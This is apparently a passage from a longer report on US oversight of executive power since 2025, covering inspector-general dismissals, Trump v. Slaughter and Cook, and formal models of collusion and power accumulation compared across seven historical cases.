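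Some of the officials President Trump dismissed were inspectors general, who audit and investigate federal agencies from inside. Others sat on commissions that Congress designed to run agencies with some independence from the president.

### What inspectors general do

Congress passed the Inspector General Act of 1978 to stop agencies' auditors from working for the people whose programmes they audited. The Act created twelve inspectors general, and later laws added many more. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) counts 70 such posts as of July 2026. The president fills 35 of them with the Senate's consent, and the heads of individual bodies, mostly smaller agencies, fill the other 35.

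An inspector general can read the agency's records, subpoena documents, hire staff independently and take complaints from employees, whose names the office must protect. The agency's head can block an audit or investigation only in some cases, on national security grounds. Inspectors general can therefore both look for problems themselves ("police patrols") and respond to complaints ("fire alarms"). But they can only recommend changes, so they depend on the people they report to for action.

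Inspectors general report both to the agency's head and to Congress. Every six months the head receives a report and must send it to Congress within 30 days. If an inspector general reports a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, the head must send that report to Congress within seven days. In both cases the head can add comments but cannot alter the findings.

The president can dismiss the inspectors general he appoints for any reason, but since 2008 he has had to notify Congress in advance, and a 2022 law requires 30 days' notice with detailed reasons specific to each case. Inspectors general therefore never had full protection from removal, but the notice rule gave Congress a month to question a dismissal and made it politically riskier. President Biden dismissed the inspector general of the Railroad Retirement Board under these rules in 2024.

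### The dismissals of January 2025

On the fifth day of his second term, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general (18 by the Congressional Research Service's count) without notifying Congress. He told reporters, "I don't know them," said some people thought some of them were unfair or not doing their jobs, and called the dismissals "a very standard thing to do." In 1981, Ronald Reagan dismissed all the inspectors general he inherited and later rehired some, but presidents did not yet have to give Congress advance notice.

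Eight of the dismissed officials sued. In September 2025, District Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had obviously broken the law but refused to reinstate the officials, Government Executive reports in *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides*. To get their jobs back while the case continued, they had to show harm that a court could not repair later, and she reasoned that the president could give notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. She did not decide whether limits on dismissing these officials were unconstitutional, as government lawyers had argued.

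The judge's reasoning follows from the way Congress wrote the Act, but it leaves the notice rule with little force, because the Act sets no penalty for breaking it. A president who ignores the rule removes the official at once, and at worst he can expect a court order that he can undo in a month. The ruling also came eight months after the dismissals, when the Senate had already begun to confirm the president's own nominees. Congress lost the most from the missing month of notice, because its committees could have used that time to ask each inspector general about current work and to test the president's reasons for the dismissals.

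### Vacancies, replacements and money

More than half of the inspector general posts that the president fills were vacant at the end of 2025, according to *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*, a count by CREW, a campaign group critical of Trump. Some of these vacancies began before his second term, including the Treasury Department's, which dated from 2019. The Congressional Research Service describes vacancies as persistently high through 2025 and 2026, and attributes this partly to the pace at which the president nominated people and the Senate considered them.

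When an inspector general's post falls vacant, a deputy normally takes over with the same legal powers. Inspectors general and their staff disagree about whether acting heads are less independent, but an acting head who wants the permanent job has a reason not to annoy the person who makes the appointment. The president can also choose a different acting head, as long as that person has recently worked in an inspector general's office. Government Executive's *Inspectors general targeted for funding cuts in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026) reports that Trump replaced acting heads at five agencies in 2025.

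René Rocque, the acting head of the Education Department's internal watchdog, had told Congress that officials were stonewalling an investigation into the effects of job cuts there. Trump replaced Rocque with Mark Priebe that December. The sequence suggests a connection but doesn't prove why Trump made the change. Nine months later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, told the president that Priebe had used the title unlawfully for four months because the time limit for acting officials had run out. Trump then nominated Priebe for the permanent post. Priebe left the agency the same day, and Rocque became acting head again, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Six Watchdogs Get Walked Through the Senate Before the Landlord Changes* (2026).

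The offices are also producing less. NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* cites figures from the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce. Inspectors general in cabinet departments issued 15 percent fewer audits on average, and a quarter fewer investigative reports, in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year than in the same months of 2020 to 2024. The Partnership revised its study, *Oversight diminished* (2026), to account for some reports that government shutdowns had delayed.

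These offices had nearly 20 percent fewer staff. If the averages are comparable, they produced about 6 percent more audits per employee than before and about 6 percent fewer investigative reports. The loss of staff could therefore explain most of the decline, even if no inspector general deliberately went easy on the administration.

The evidence that some inspectors general did go easy on the administration is weaker. Eleven current and former employees told NOTUS that new inspectors general had promoted the president and his appointees, but unhappy staff are the most likely to talk to reporters. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025), a left-leaning research group, found that few inspectors general had published investigations of alleged misconduct by the administration in its first nine months. It suggests that fear of retribution may be one reason. Nine months is also a short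 time to investigate a department and publish the result.

Inspectors general share a council that trains their staff, investigates complaints against them and hosts many of their websites. Their offices contribute most of its funding, but the president's Office of Management and Budget has to release the money each year. In September 2025 the budget office decided not to release it. Its spokesman called inspectors general "corrupt, partisan," and said that the public would stop funding them, according to the Daily Herald's *Trump administration moves to defund inspector general watchdog group*.

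The council shut down for more than a month. Cutting off this one small budget took down the shared library of inspectors' reports and the web pages where employees and the public could report fraud at many agencies. Two Republican senators, Susan Collins and Chuck Grassley, wrote to the budget office that Congress had already provided the money and that the office alone would be to blame for the damage. The office released funds in November.

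*Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that GAO found flaws in how the council handles complaints against inspectors general. The Congressional Research Service notes that in May 2026, six months after the council regained its funding, GAO recommended more consistent procedures and better reporting.

The administration has also drawn inspectors general into its work. In March 2026 Trump included them in a task force against fraud, and some of their offices now have political appointees in management. Biden's officials had also involved them in designing anti-fraud programmes, and stopping fraud early saves money. But an inspector general who helps design a programme may later have to audit it. *The identity crisis threatening federal watchdogs* (Lerner, 2026) describes the profession as caught between the executive branch's priorities and the independence the law requires.

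### Humphrey's Executor, Slaughter and Cook

Members of independent commissions had much stronger protection from dismissal than inspectors general did. The law let the president dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." Franklin Roosevelt dismissed commissioner William Humphrey without giving such a cause. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt, holding that Congress could shield FTC members because the agency's work was partly like a legislature's and partly like a court's. Congress later created dozens of agencies with similar rules.

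In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them did not fit his priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts. On 29 June 2026, six Supreme Court justices ruled against her in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice John Roberts argued from the text of the constitution, which vests "the executive Power" in a president. No president can carry out the laws alone, Roberts reasoned, so subordinates use the president's power on his behalf, and he can answer for what they do only if he can dismiss them. The FTC issues binding rules, enforces them and sues companies, all of which the Court regards as executive power, so the president must be able to dismiss its members at will. Roberts also relied on history. In 1789 the first Congress debated who could dismiss department heads, and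 Madison argued that the president could, so that officials would depend on the president and the president "on the community." Early presidents and later courts mostly accepted that view.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) summarises her argument that the constitution contains nothing specific about dismissing officials, that the convention that wrote it did not debate the subject, and that early politicians and judges held more varied views than the majority admits. Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887, and in her view such an unsettled record did not justify striking down their protections. Her historical objection is serious because the majority draws a firm rule from what the constitution implies.

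Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but worried about the result. Congress has given these agencies the power to write rules and judge cases, and in Gorsuch's words, "now the President enjoys control over all those powers too" (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). He wants those powers to go back to Congress and the courts, but he expects a president would veto a law that did this, so Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to pass it.

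The same day, the Court treated the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates, differently. In August 2025 Trump had told Lisa Cook, one of its governors, that he was dismissing her because she might have made false statements on mortgage agreements. In *Trump v. Cook*, five justices let her stay in office while her lawsuit continues. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, they found she was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. They also upheld the governors' protection from dismissal, because the Federal Reserve follows the tradition of two early national banks that presidents did not control.

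Trump could still dismiss Cook if he followed the procedure and showed sufficient cause. Sotomayor, who joined the majority in Cook's case, asked in her *Slaughter* dissent why the constitution should make an exception only for agencies that affect monetary policy. The majority's historical argument partly answers her question, but the Federal Reserve also regulates banks, and Congress could have given similar practical reasons for protecting other agencies from political pressure.

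### Career civil servants

Most federal employees are career civil servants. Managers can dismiss them only for cause, and they can usually appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. On his first day back in office, Trump ordered a new category for career posts that influence policy. Employees in those posts would lose most of this protection. His administration estimated that the category would cover about 50,000 posts. Unions challenged the order in court, and the government's personnel office adopted a final rule implementing the order in February 2026.

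*Slaughter* did not decide whether civil service protections are constitutional. Those protections rest largely on nineteenth-century rulings, which the Congressional Research Service thinks the decision may have put in doubt. The decision may also weaken the protections indirectly, because the law shielded the board's members from dismissal in much the same way as FTC commissioners. The president may now be able to dismiss at will the people who decide employees' appeals. *Key oversight and federal workforce nominees confirmed by Senate* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Senate confirmed several nominees to oversight and personnel bodies, some of which the administration had cut or weakened.

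Making government employees easier to dismiss also affects inspectors general. Their staff are mostly civil servants, and many of their tips come from employees in the agencies they watch. Those employees take a bigger risk by reporting a superior when they are easier to dismiss, even though other laws forbid retaliation.

### The case for presidential control

*Slaughter* rests on the theory of the *unitary executive*, which holds that all executive power belongs to the president, who must therefore be able to control everyone who uses it. The theory's appeal is clearest for a voter who dislikes what the FTC does. The commission enforces about 80 laws and has collected billions of dollars in penalties, but voters cannot remove a commissioner. Before *Slaughter*, the president they elected could not remove one over policy either. Alexander Hamilton warned in 1788 that spreading executive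 power among several people "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility."

The Supreme Court adds that officials who do not answer to the president often answer to Congress instead. In practice, this can mean answering to a committee chair elected by only one state or district. The Court also finds no clear limit to Slaughter's argument. If Congress could protect any official from removal whenever that seemed reasonable, it could put most of the government beyond an elected president's control.

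Earlier cases support this position. Hoover lasted 48 years under presidents who could have dismissed him, and legal protection would have made removing him even harder. In Hungary, Orbán gave allies terms of up to twelve years, and a newly elected government had to work around them. An American president with a friendly Senate could have done something similar by filling protected posts with loyalists. Smith (2026) stresses in *Trump v. Slaughter*, an article for the conservative Daily Signal, that the ruling gives the removal power to "any president," so a Democrat could use it to remove Trump's appointees.

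The argument for letting a president dismiss officials is strong when those officials make policy, but even then dismissals can weaken oversight. The law allowed no more than three of the FTC's five members to come from one party. Members from the other party could see the commission's files and object in public, so they also acted as monitors. A president can now dismiss them and leave only people who owe him their jobs.

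### Why a monitor is different

A president who replaces an FTC commissioner gains control of a policy that voters can still judge, but replacing an inspector general gives him influence over what voters and Congress find out. The case for presidential control depends on voters being able to hold the president responsible, which requires information he has not selected. Madison's warning about officials who depend on those they are meant to check applies to inspectors general, who have reason to avoid the subjects that matter most to a president who can dismiss them without explanation.

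Somebody has to be able to remove inspectors general who are lazy, partisan or wrong, and the 1978 Act already let the president do so. The rule Trump broke required him only to wait 30 days and explain each dismissal. The wait would have interfered very little with his control of the executive branch, and the explanations would have been easy to give if he had evidence against the inspectors general. The White House called them "rogue, partisan bureaucrats" but gave no detailed reasons for dismissing any of them.

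The Congressional Research Service says it is unclear how *Slaughter* affects inspectors general, so it is also unclear how much more protection Congress could now give them. Congress could argue that they mostly examine the government itself, whereas the Court was concerned with agencies that enforce laws against private parties. But inspectors general also investigate contractors, and some can make arrests, so courts might well strike down a law that allowed their dismissal only for cause. This uncertainty is one reason for the interest in moving watchdogs out of the executive branch.

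### Comparisons with other countries

The Carnegie Endowment compared the United States in 2025 with other countries whose elected leaders had weakened democracy, and saw the same pattern of executive aggrandizement in Trump's second term. The comparison predates *Slaughter* and the 2026 elections. "Executive aggrandizement" describes the combined effect of many actions, so the label does not establish whether any one of them was lawful.

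Orbán's government removed Hungary's chief judge in its second year by changing the law, whereas Trump dismissed the inspectors general in his first week, against a law that he left in place. He dismissed the commissioners on a reading of the constitution that contradicted a 90-year-old precedent but that the Supreme Court later adopted, so those dismissals now look lawful. The Supreme Court's ruling makes it hard to call every dismissal an attack on the law, and Reyes's ruling on the inspectors general makes it hard to defend all of them as lawful.

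Damage to accountability alone does not count as backsliding under Waldner and Lust's rule. The opposition was still able to win the next national election.

Courts have stopped some of the president's actions, but often slowly or only temporarily. Judges reinstated Slaughter and a member of the labour relations board, but the Supreme Court then suspended those orders. Cook is the clearest example of an official the courts kept in office. Even when an order stands, an agency may try to get around it. In November 2026, Government Executive reported that a judge found the Department of Veterans Affairs had tried to "subvert" her rulings restoring its workers' bargaining rights, but she declined to modify her earlier order.

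### What the 2026 midterms change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. They will then be able to subpoena records and compel witnesses. NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026) reports that they plan inquiries into the president's business interests, among other subjects. Robert Garcia, who is expected to lead the House's main oversight committee, advised the administration to "LAWYER UP." The outgoing Republican majorities had the same formal powers but less reason to use them against a president of their own party. Partisan rivalry gives Democrats more reason to investigate, but also an incentive to choose embarrassing subjects over important ones.

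Committees cannot fully replace inspectors general, who have staff who already know the agency and a legal right to see its records. An administration can fight a committee's subpoena in court for months or years. The Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute a witness who defies one. Democrats also have only a thin majority in the Senate (Soisson, 2026, *What does it actually mean to flip Congress?*), and Trump can veto their bills. Democrats are therefore unlikely to pass new protections for watchdogs before 2029 unless they attach them to spending bills that he needs.

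The new Senate majority can refuse to confirm Trump's nominees, which gives Republicans a reason to hurry. Trump has nominated inspectors general for six agencies, and Senate committees began advancing them soon after the election. Dennis Kirk, the nominee for the Interior Department, helped write Project 2025, a conservative plan for Trump's second term. In August a Democratic congressman said Kirk had started working in the inspector general's office before he was formally nominated, according to Bureaucracy Times. Kirk has promised independent oversight, and the Republican chairman of the committee considering his nomination called him well qualified. *NASA and FCC Nominations Advance Out of Committee Despite Democratic Boycott* (2026) reports that another committee approved the nominee for NASA on 18 November with no Democrats present, although its rules require Democrats to attend.

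The next president could dismiss all six after giving 30 days' notice, because Trump's choices have the same weak protection that he exploited in January 2025. By contrast, the president cannot dismiss the comptroller general, who runs GAO for a fifteen-year term. GAO also rules on whether a president has unlawfully withheld money that Congress approved. Trump's nominee, Eric Ueland, has been a senior official in the budget office, which makes many of the decisions to withhold money. A committee had approved him by 1 December (Heckman, *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*, 2026). The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, has promised a "bipartisan process" for choosing the comptroller general if the decision falls to the new Senate (Heckman, *Trump’s pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress*, 2026). Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, is keeping Ueland out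 of the group of nominees whom the Senate plans to confirm in a single vote, so Republicans would have to hold a separate vote on him before January.

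## Formal models of why overseers let power accumulate

In most of the seven cases, someone could legally have stopped the official early on but did not. Historians explain each failure by its circumstances. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of such failures, in which people choose what best serves their goals given what they know. Researchers can use a model to check whether an explanation is consistent and what has to be true for it to work, but not to establish what happened in Moscow or Lima.

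### Why small steps escape resistance

Suppose an official plans ten steps, and an overseer loses 5 units from each one. The overseer can stop all further steps at any time, but she loses 20 units by doing so. If she judges each step separately, she never resists, because 5 is less than 20, and she ends up losing 50.

Shortsightedness would explain this, but an overseer who expects all ten steps should resist the first, accepting a loss of 20 to avoid a loss of 50. Resisting remains worthwhile through the sixth step, when she still stands to lose 25 from the five steps left. From the seventh step on, she does no better by resisting than by giving in. In *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, Luo and Przeworski (2023) start from the question of why people who will suffer from the end result fail to react in time.

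Part of the answer is that she does not know there will be ten steps. The first might be an ordinary reform, and resisting it would waste 20. Resistance also usually requires many people to act at the same time. If an official takes over the courts one year, the broadcasters the next and the universities after that, each group may face him alone. In *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, Haggard draws on sixteen cases to argue that incremental abuses "divide and disorient oppositions." Political Violence at a Glance's *The Anatomy of Backsliding* adds that opponents and foreign observers struggle to say when a government crossed a line, and that the governments of Hungary and Poland exploited this.

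The four models below go further, because their overseers do look ahead. They still let power accumulate, for a different reason in each model.

### A monitor with a price

The economist Jean Tirole modelled an organisation with an owner, a worker and a supervisor who sometimes finds evidence about the worker. The supervisor cannot forge evidence, but she can hide it, and the worker can pay her to do so. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, published as an article in 1986), he argued that such collusion can greatly reduce both supervision and the flow of information to the top.

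The owner can respond by paying the supervisor more for a report than the worker could pay for her silence. Her pay then depends on what she happens to find, and if she dislikes risk, she will want compensation for it. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) describes the best contract in Tirole's model as a compromise between discouraging collusion and insuring the supervisor.

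In a hypothetical example, an official gains *G* = 100 from a hidden act, and a monitor earns *w* = 40 for reporting it. Only a share *k* = 0.6 of any bribe's value reaches the monitor, because the parties have to hide the money or replace it with favours. (Tirole added a loss of this kind in a 1992 version of the model.) The smallest bribe the monitor will accept is therefore *w*/*k* = 40/0.6, or about 66.7. The official keeps the other 33.3, so he still profits from the act.

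| Arrangement | Price of silence | Official's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Two independent monitors, either of whom can report | 133.3 | −33.3 |
| Two monitors, one of them appointed by the official | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Two monitors who must both sign a report | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Two independent monitors, each of whom expects to lose 30 by reporting | 33.3 | 66.7 |

A second independent monitor makes the act unprofitable, because the official has to bribe both. The owner does not have to pay more in rewards. If only the first monitor to report receives the 40, each can still expect the full amount for reporting while the other stays silent.

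The official can undo this protection by appointing one of the monitors. A loyal appointee keeps quiet without a bribe, so the total bribe needed falls back to 66.7. Requiring both monitors to sign the report has the same effect, because either can then block it. Intimidation also lowers the bribe, as the last row shows. If reporting brings a reward of 40 but lost promotion or harassment reduces the monitor's payoff by 30, a bribe of 16.7 is enough for each monitor.

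With *n* independent monitors, bribery is no longer worthwhile when *n* × *w* exceeds *k* × *G*. Two monitors are enough when the hidden act is worth 100, but the owner would need sixteen if it were worth 1,000. A design that deters padded contracts may therefore fail against someone trying to keep control of a government.

Tirole's model assumes that the parties keep their corrupt bargain, although no court would enforce it. Montesinos had to enforce his with monthly instalments and videotapes. The model also covers only one kind of collusion, in which the supervisor finds something and hides it. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a second kind, in which a worker pays the supervisor in advance not to look. It shows that the owner can ignore this danger if monitoring takes little effort and is likely to turn something up. Neither condition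 usually holds when monitoring a secret service. The Peruvian congressman who took money to steer an inquiry away from Montesinos made a deal close to this second kind.

A more serious problem is that most public monitors earn nothing by reporting. If *w* is zero, the official doesn't need to bribe them to stay silent. A lack of bribery is therefore poor evidence that oversight works. The House members who listened to Hoover describe his disruption programs had little to gain by objecting, so he did not need to bribe them.

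The model also needs an owner who wants the truth and sets the rewards. Its main remedy is unavailable if the person at the top benefits from the hidden act.

### Colleagues who see only part of what the leader does

A dictator's colleagues cannot rely on a contract with him, because no independent court will enforce it. Milan Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009) models a leader who is supposed to share power with a ruling coalition but can take more than his share in steps of a fixed size. His colleagues see these steps only imperfectly and can punish him only by revolting. Each step he gets away with makes a later revolt less likely to succeed.

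Another invented example, much simpler than Svolik's mathematics, shows the difficulty. Honest power-sharing is worth 80 to the colleagues, and living under a leader who has taken over is worth 10. A successful revolt is worth 60, because fighting harms even the winners, and a failed one is worth −100. The colleagues do not know whether the leader is honest. Each hidden step he takes lowers a revolt's chance of success by ten percentage points.

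| Chance that a revolt succeeds | Expected value of revolting | How sure the colleagues must be that he is taking over |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 44 | 51% |
| 80% | 28 | 74% |
| 70% | 12 | 97% |
| 60% | −4 | They give in even if certain |

At the start, the overseers should revolt if they think the leader is slightly more likely than not to be cheating. After two steps they need to be almost certain, and after three it is too late to revolt. Evidence usually builds up over time, but in this example the amount they need also grows. If they have an 80 percent chance of missing each step, the leader has about an even chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent) of taking all three unnoticed.

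In Svolik's model, a credible threat of revolt keeps restraining some leaders, while others become so strong that nobody can threaten them. This helps explain why some dictators last a year and others last decades. In *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) trace the result to two conditions together: colleagues have imperfect information about what the leader does, and neither side can make a binding promise. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that councils and ruling parties help because regular meetings make a leader's behaviour easier to see, but only while his colleagues could still carry out their threat to revolt.

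The weak point of this explanation is that it relies on secrecy. Colleagues can hardly miss dismissals and promotions in their own party, and Stalin's rivals heard Lenin's warning about him read aloud. A model by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, which Gehlbach and colleagues describe, explains inaction without assuming secrecy. Suppose three leaders have power 3, 4 and 5, and any group can eliminate the others if it has more power than they do. The two weaker leaders could remove the strongest, since 3 + 4 is more than 5. But the weakest refuses because the leader with power 4 would then remove him, so all three stay in place.

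This model treats each leader's power as fixed. If the strongest can raise his own from 5 to 8, say by appointing provincial officials, the other two can no longer stop him even if they unite. Together, the two ideas give a plausible account of the Politburo in the mid-1920s. Stalin's colleagues feared one another too much to act while they could, and meanwhile his power grew.

In *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics*, Luo (2023) models a ruler and an opposition who both observe exactly how strong the ruler is. The opposition is tempted to fight before he becomes too strong to beat. Under some conditions, he therefore stops short of the greatest power he could physically reach, because crossing a certain limit would start a fight he would rather avoid. Several such limits may be possible, and the two sides have to settle on the same one. If each suspects that the other will not respect it, they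 fight anyway.

### A court that values flexibility

Courts in a democracy do not need to revolt to stop an executive. In *Executive Absolutism*, Howell, Shepsle and Wolton (2023) model a court with the strongest legal check they can give it, a ruling that permanently ends the growth of the executive's power, and find that the court still keeps approving more power.

In the model, the executive's authority over some subject, such as immigration, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). In each period the executive claims a level of authority. If the court upholds the claim, that level becomes a permanent right. If the court rejects it, authority stays forever at the highest level already approved. The executive always wants more authority. The court has a preferred level, κ, for normal times, but events can raise or lower it by an amount θ. The court's loss in each period is the square of the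 gap between the actual level and κ + θ.

Suppose κ is 0.3, the executive already has 0.3, and in a quiet year he claims 0.31. If the court upholds the claim, its loss that year is only 0.01 squared, or 0.0001. If it rejects the claim, his authority is frozen at 0.3, and the court can't raise it even if a war or a financial collapse later makes it want him to have far more. The immediate loss shrinks towards zero as the claim gets smaller, but the value of being able to grant more authority later does not. The court will therefore accept a small enough claim in any circumstances.

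The executive knows this and never asks for too much. Over time his authority approaches 1 with certainty, even though the court foresees it. The full working paper, Howell, Shepsle and Wolton's *Executive Absolutism* (2020), points out that the severity of the sanction helps the executive, because the court is reluctant to impose one that would also disable him in an emergency. The court in the model has no trouble getting information or enforcing its rulings, though real courts often do.

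An executive's large claims to power succeed in emergencies, and authority grows faster in more volatile countries. A court that has conceded less so far may concede more next time, because it has more flexibility to lose. Judges who expect a successor friendlier to the executive become stricter before they leave, because they expect the executive's power to grow faster. Regular changes of government do not stop power from accumulating unless incumbents are at a considerable disadvantage in elections, which would make them fear what an opponent could do with the powers they had won.

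The proof that the executive will gain complete authority depends on strong assumptions. If the court values next year at 90 percent of this year, there must be some possible emergency, however unlikely, that would raise the court's preferred level of executive authority by more than 10, on a scale where complete authority is 1. If the worst possible emergencies are milder, the court may stop approving claims once the executive has a lot of authority, and he may never get the rest.

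A second strong assumption is that precedent is permanent. Howell and colleagues tried a gentler rule, under which a rejection blocks only claims at least as large as the rejected one. The court still always accepted some further claim, but they could prove that authority becomes complete only in the cases of very impatient or very patient executives. Real courts sometimes reverse themselves, especially when their membership changes. The published version accordingly calls the accumulation of power "often persistent", whereas the working paper called it persistent.

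### Voters who see every step

In Luo and Przeworski's model, erosion happens even though voters notice all of it. Each term, the incumbent can take a step that raises φ, his chance of staying in office after voters have turned against him. φ starts at zero, and gains carry over from one term to the next. A leader who has reached φ = 0.3 has a 30% chance of surviving an election he would otherwise lose.

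In their review of these theories, Grillo, Luo and colleagues set out the choice that voters face. Voters' preferred policy might be at 0, the incumbent's at 0.2, and the challenger's at either 0 or −1. If voters' loss is the square of the distance between their preferred policy and the winner's, they lose 0.04 a term under the incumbent and 1 under the extreme challenger. Voters who face the extreme challenger know that supporting the incumbent will make him harder to remove, but removing him now to protect their future choices would immediately increase their loss by 0.96.

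Democracy can erode in two ways. If voters like the incumbent much better than the challengers they expect, the right to replace him is worth little to them, and they knowingly let him weaken it. If they dislike him so much that they would vote for anyone else, he gains nothing by holding back, so he takes every step he can. In a working-paper version, Luo and Przeworski (2021) called the first route "populism" and the second "polarization". Democracy is safe between these extremes, but even then voters have to let the more appealing incumbents gain some security in office.

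The second route implies, uncomfortably for an opposition, that voters deter an incumbent only if they will reward him for leaving the rules alone. If they are certain to reject him whatever he does, their threat gives him no reason to stop.

A model by Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, which Grillo and colleagues also review, better fits voters who find out too late. In the model, voters cannot tell whether a leader who proposes to reform institutions only wants strong policies or is a "closet autocrat" who wants power for its own sake. Both types propose the same reform, the largest that voters will accept. Voters who want big policy changes accept more risk, and they may regret it once they learn which type they elected.

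Luo and Przeworski leave out courts, legislatures and the leader's own party. They also treat the electorate as one person, so "consent" is hard to apply to a country where a government wins with less than half the vote. Other models lead to opposite conclusions about popularity. One by Hollyer and colleagues implies that a charismatic leader is more dangerous than a weak one because his party will not risk losing him. In most models, polarization makes voters more willing to excuse a leader on their own side, but in one by Grillo and Prato it can discourage him from attacking democracy at all. Because the results are so sensitive to assumptions, someone designing a check should not rely on only one of these models.

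### How fast, and how visibly

The models imply different things about the pace of capture and about who can see it.

| Overseer | Why the overseer gives way | Speed | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid monitor | Silence pays better than reporting | As fast as the official can pay; silence lasts only while it pays | The monitor, but not the public or the monitor's superior |
| Leader's colleagues | They cannot be sure until a revolt would fail | Gradual at first; few limits after the threat fails | Colleagues see parts of it; it becomes obvious when it is too late |
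| Court | It wants the executive able to meet future emergencies | Uneven, with the largest gains in emergencies | Everyone, since the court approves it in public rulings |
| Voters | They prefer the incumbent, or he has already lost them | One step per term, of unpredictable size | Everyone |

Better information therefore helps only in some of these situations. A leaked videotape can destroy a bribery network, and an early warning can save a dictator's colleagues. But the court and the voters in these models already know everything relevant. They need an easier way to refuse, such as a court order that expires or a challenger they find acceptable.

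### Matching the models to the cases

Peru fits Tirole's model best. Montesinos bribed the monitors one by one, paid the most to channel owners, any one of whom could expose him, and lost control soon after a channel he had not bribed broadcast the tape. The fit is imperfect because Fujimori, the president whom the intelligence service was supposed to serve, was taking part.

The timing of Stalin's rise fits Svolik's model, but its secrecy fits less well, and the fear of Trotsky fits Acemoglu's model. By the end of two Chinese episodes, the ruler's threat also no longer worked, because Zhao Gao's relatives commanded the palace guards and eunuchs commanded the late Tang army. But all four models omit the earlier stage, in which an intermediary controls the ruler's documents. The nearest equivalent in the worked example is an official who monitors himself, which reduces the price of silence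 to zero.

Hungary is the clearest match for Luo and Przeworski's model. Fidesz published its laws, and voters re-elected it three times, then removed it when a more attractive challenger appeared. But in the model, the advantage an incumbent builds up belongs to him personally. Orbán's electoral law favoured whichever party came first, so in 2026 it helped his opponents.

The model by Howell and colleagues only partly fits the United States since 2025. The Supreme Court has enlarged the president's authority, as in the model, but it did so by overturning its 1935 refusal to do so, which the model's rules forbid, and it relied more on the constitution's text and history than on any need to meet emergencies. The dismissal of inspectors general resembles the third row of the bribery table, in which the official chooses one of his own monitors.

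Their model fits Hoover's FBI rather better, although attorneys general gave the approvals there. Hoover treated any past permission as permanent, and his superiors were reluctant to restrict him on national security. The model leaves out the presidents' own interest in what he collected. All four models assume that the overseer, left alone, would prefer that the abuse not happen.

Iran-Contra fits none of the four models, because none of them allows for an official moving his work to a place the overseer does not watch. Congress did refuse, in a law that Reagan signed. In Howell's model a refusal takes effect automatically, so the law would have ended the matter, but North's operation continued with money from other sources.

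## What the seven cases share and where they differ

None of the formal models covers all seven cases, but comparing the cases is still useful. The table below compares them by the four things a monitor needs: information, independence, the power to act and a reason to act. Deciding which failed first takes some judgement, because several often failed within a few years of each other.

| Case | Office held | Formal monitor | Main route | What failed first | What exposed it | How it ended |
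|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperial China | Chancellor, palace commissioners, head of the secret police | The emperor; in the Ming, also the Censorate | Handling the emperor's documents | Information (Qin), power to act (late Tang), reason to act (Ming) | Much of the court already knew | A killing, a massacre and a new emperor |
| Stalin | General secretary | Central Committee and party Congress | Appointments | Reason to act | Lenin's notes, read to senior delegates | Stalin ruled until he died |
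| Hoover | FBI director | Attorney general, Congress, courts | Control of files | Information for attorneys general, reason to act for Congress | A burglary, a reporter's lawsuit and a Senate inquiry | Hoover died in office, and reforms followed |
| Iran-Contra | National Security Council staff | Congress | Private and foreign proxies | Information | A crashed plane and a Lebanese magazine | Trials, overturned convictions and pardons |
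| Montesinos | Presidential adviser | Congress, courts, elections board | Bribery | Independence | A stolen videotape | The government fell and Montesinos went to prison |
| Hungary | Prime minister | Constitutional Court, prosecutors, auditors, the EU | New laws and a new constitution | Independence | The laws were public | Orbán lost the 2026 election |
| United States since 2025 | President | Inspectors general, commissions, Congress, courts | Dismissals | Independence | The dismissals were public | Unresolved |

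Lack of information was the first problem in only some of the cases. Stalin's colleagues, Hoover's friends in Congress and Hungarian judges all knew enough to object.

One failure also tended to cause others. The second Qin emperor first stopped getting honest advice and later lost the power to act. In Peru, a compliant judge helped to silence a television channel.

Routine inspections ended none of the seven cases. This is weaker evidence against inspections than it appears, because an inspection that works stops an official before he becomes powerful enough for historians to study.

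### Differences that matter for oversight

Hoover, the National Security Council staff and Montesinos all relied on secrecy, and their secret operations broke down within about ten weeks of the first big leak, though Hoover kept his post. Orbán and Trump acted mostly in public, so a leak could harm them much less. Someone defending a check on power against a public effort to weaken it needs allies with votes or legal powers more than another source inside the government.

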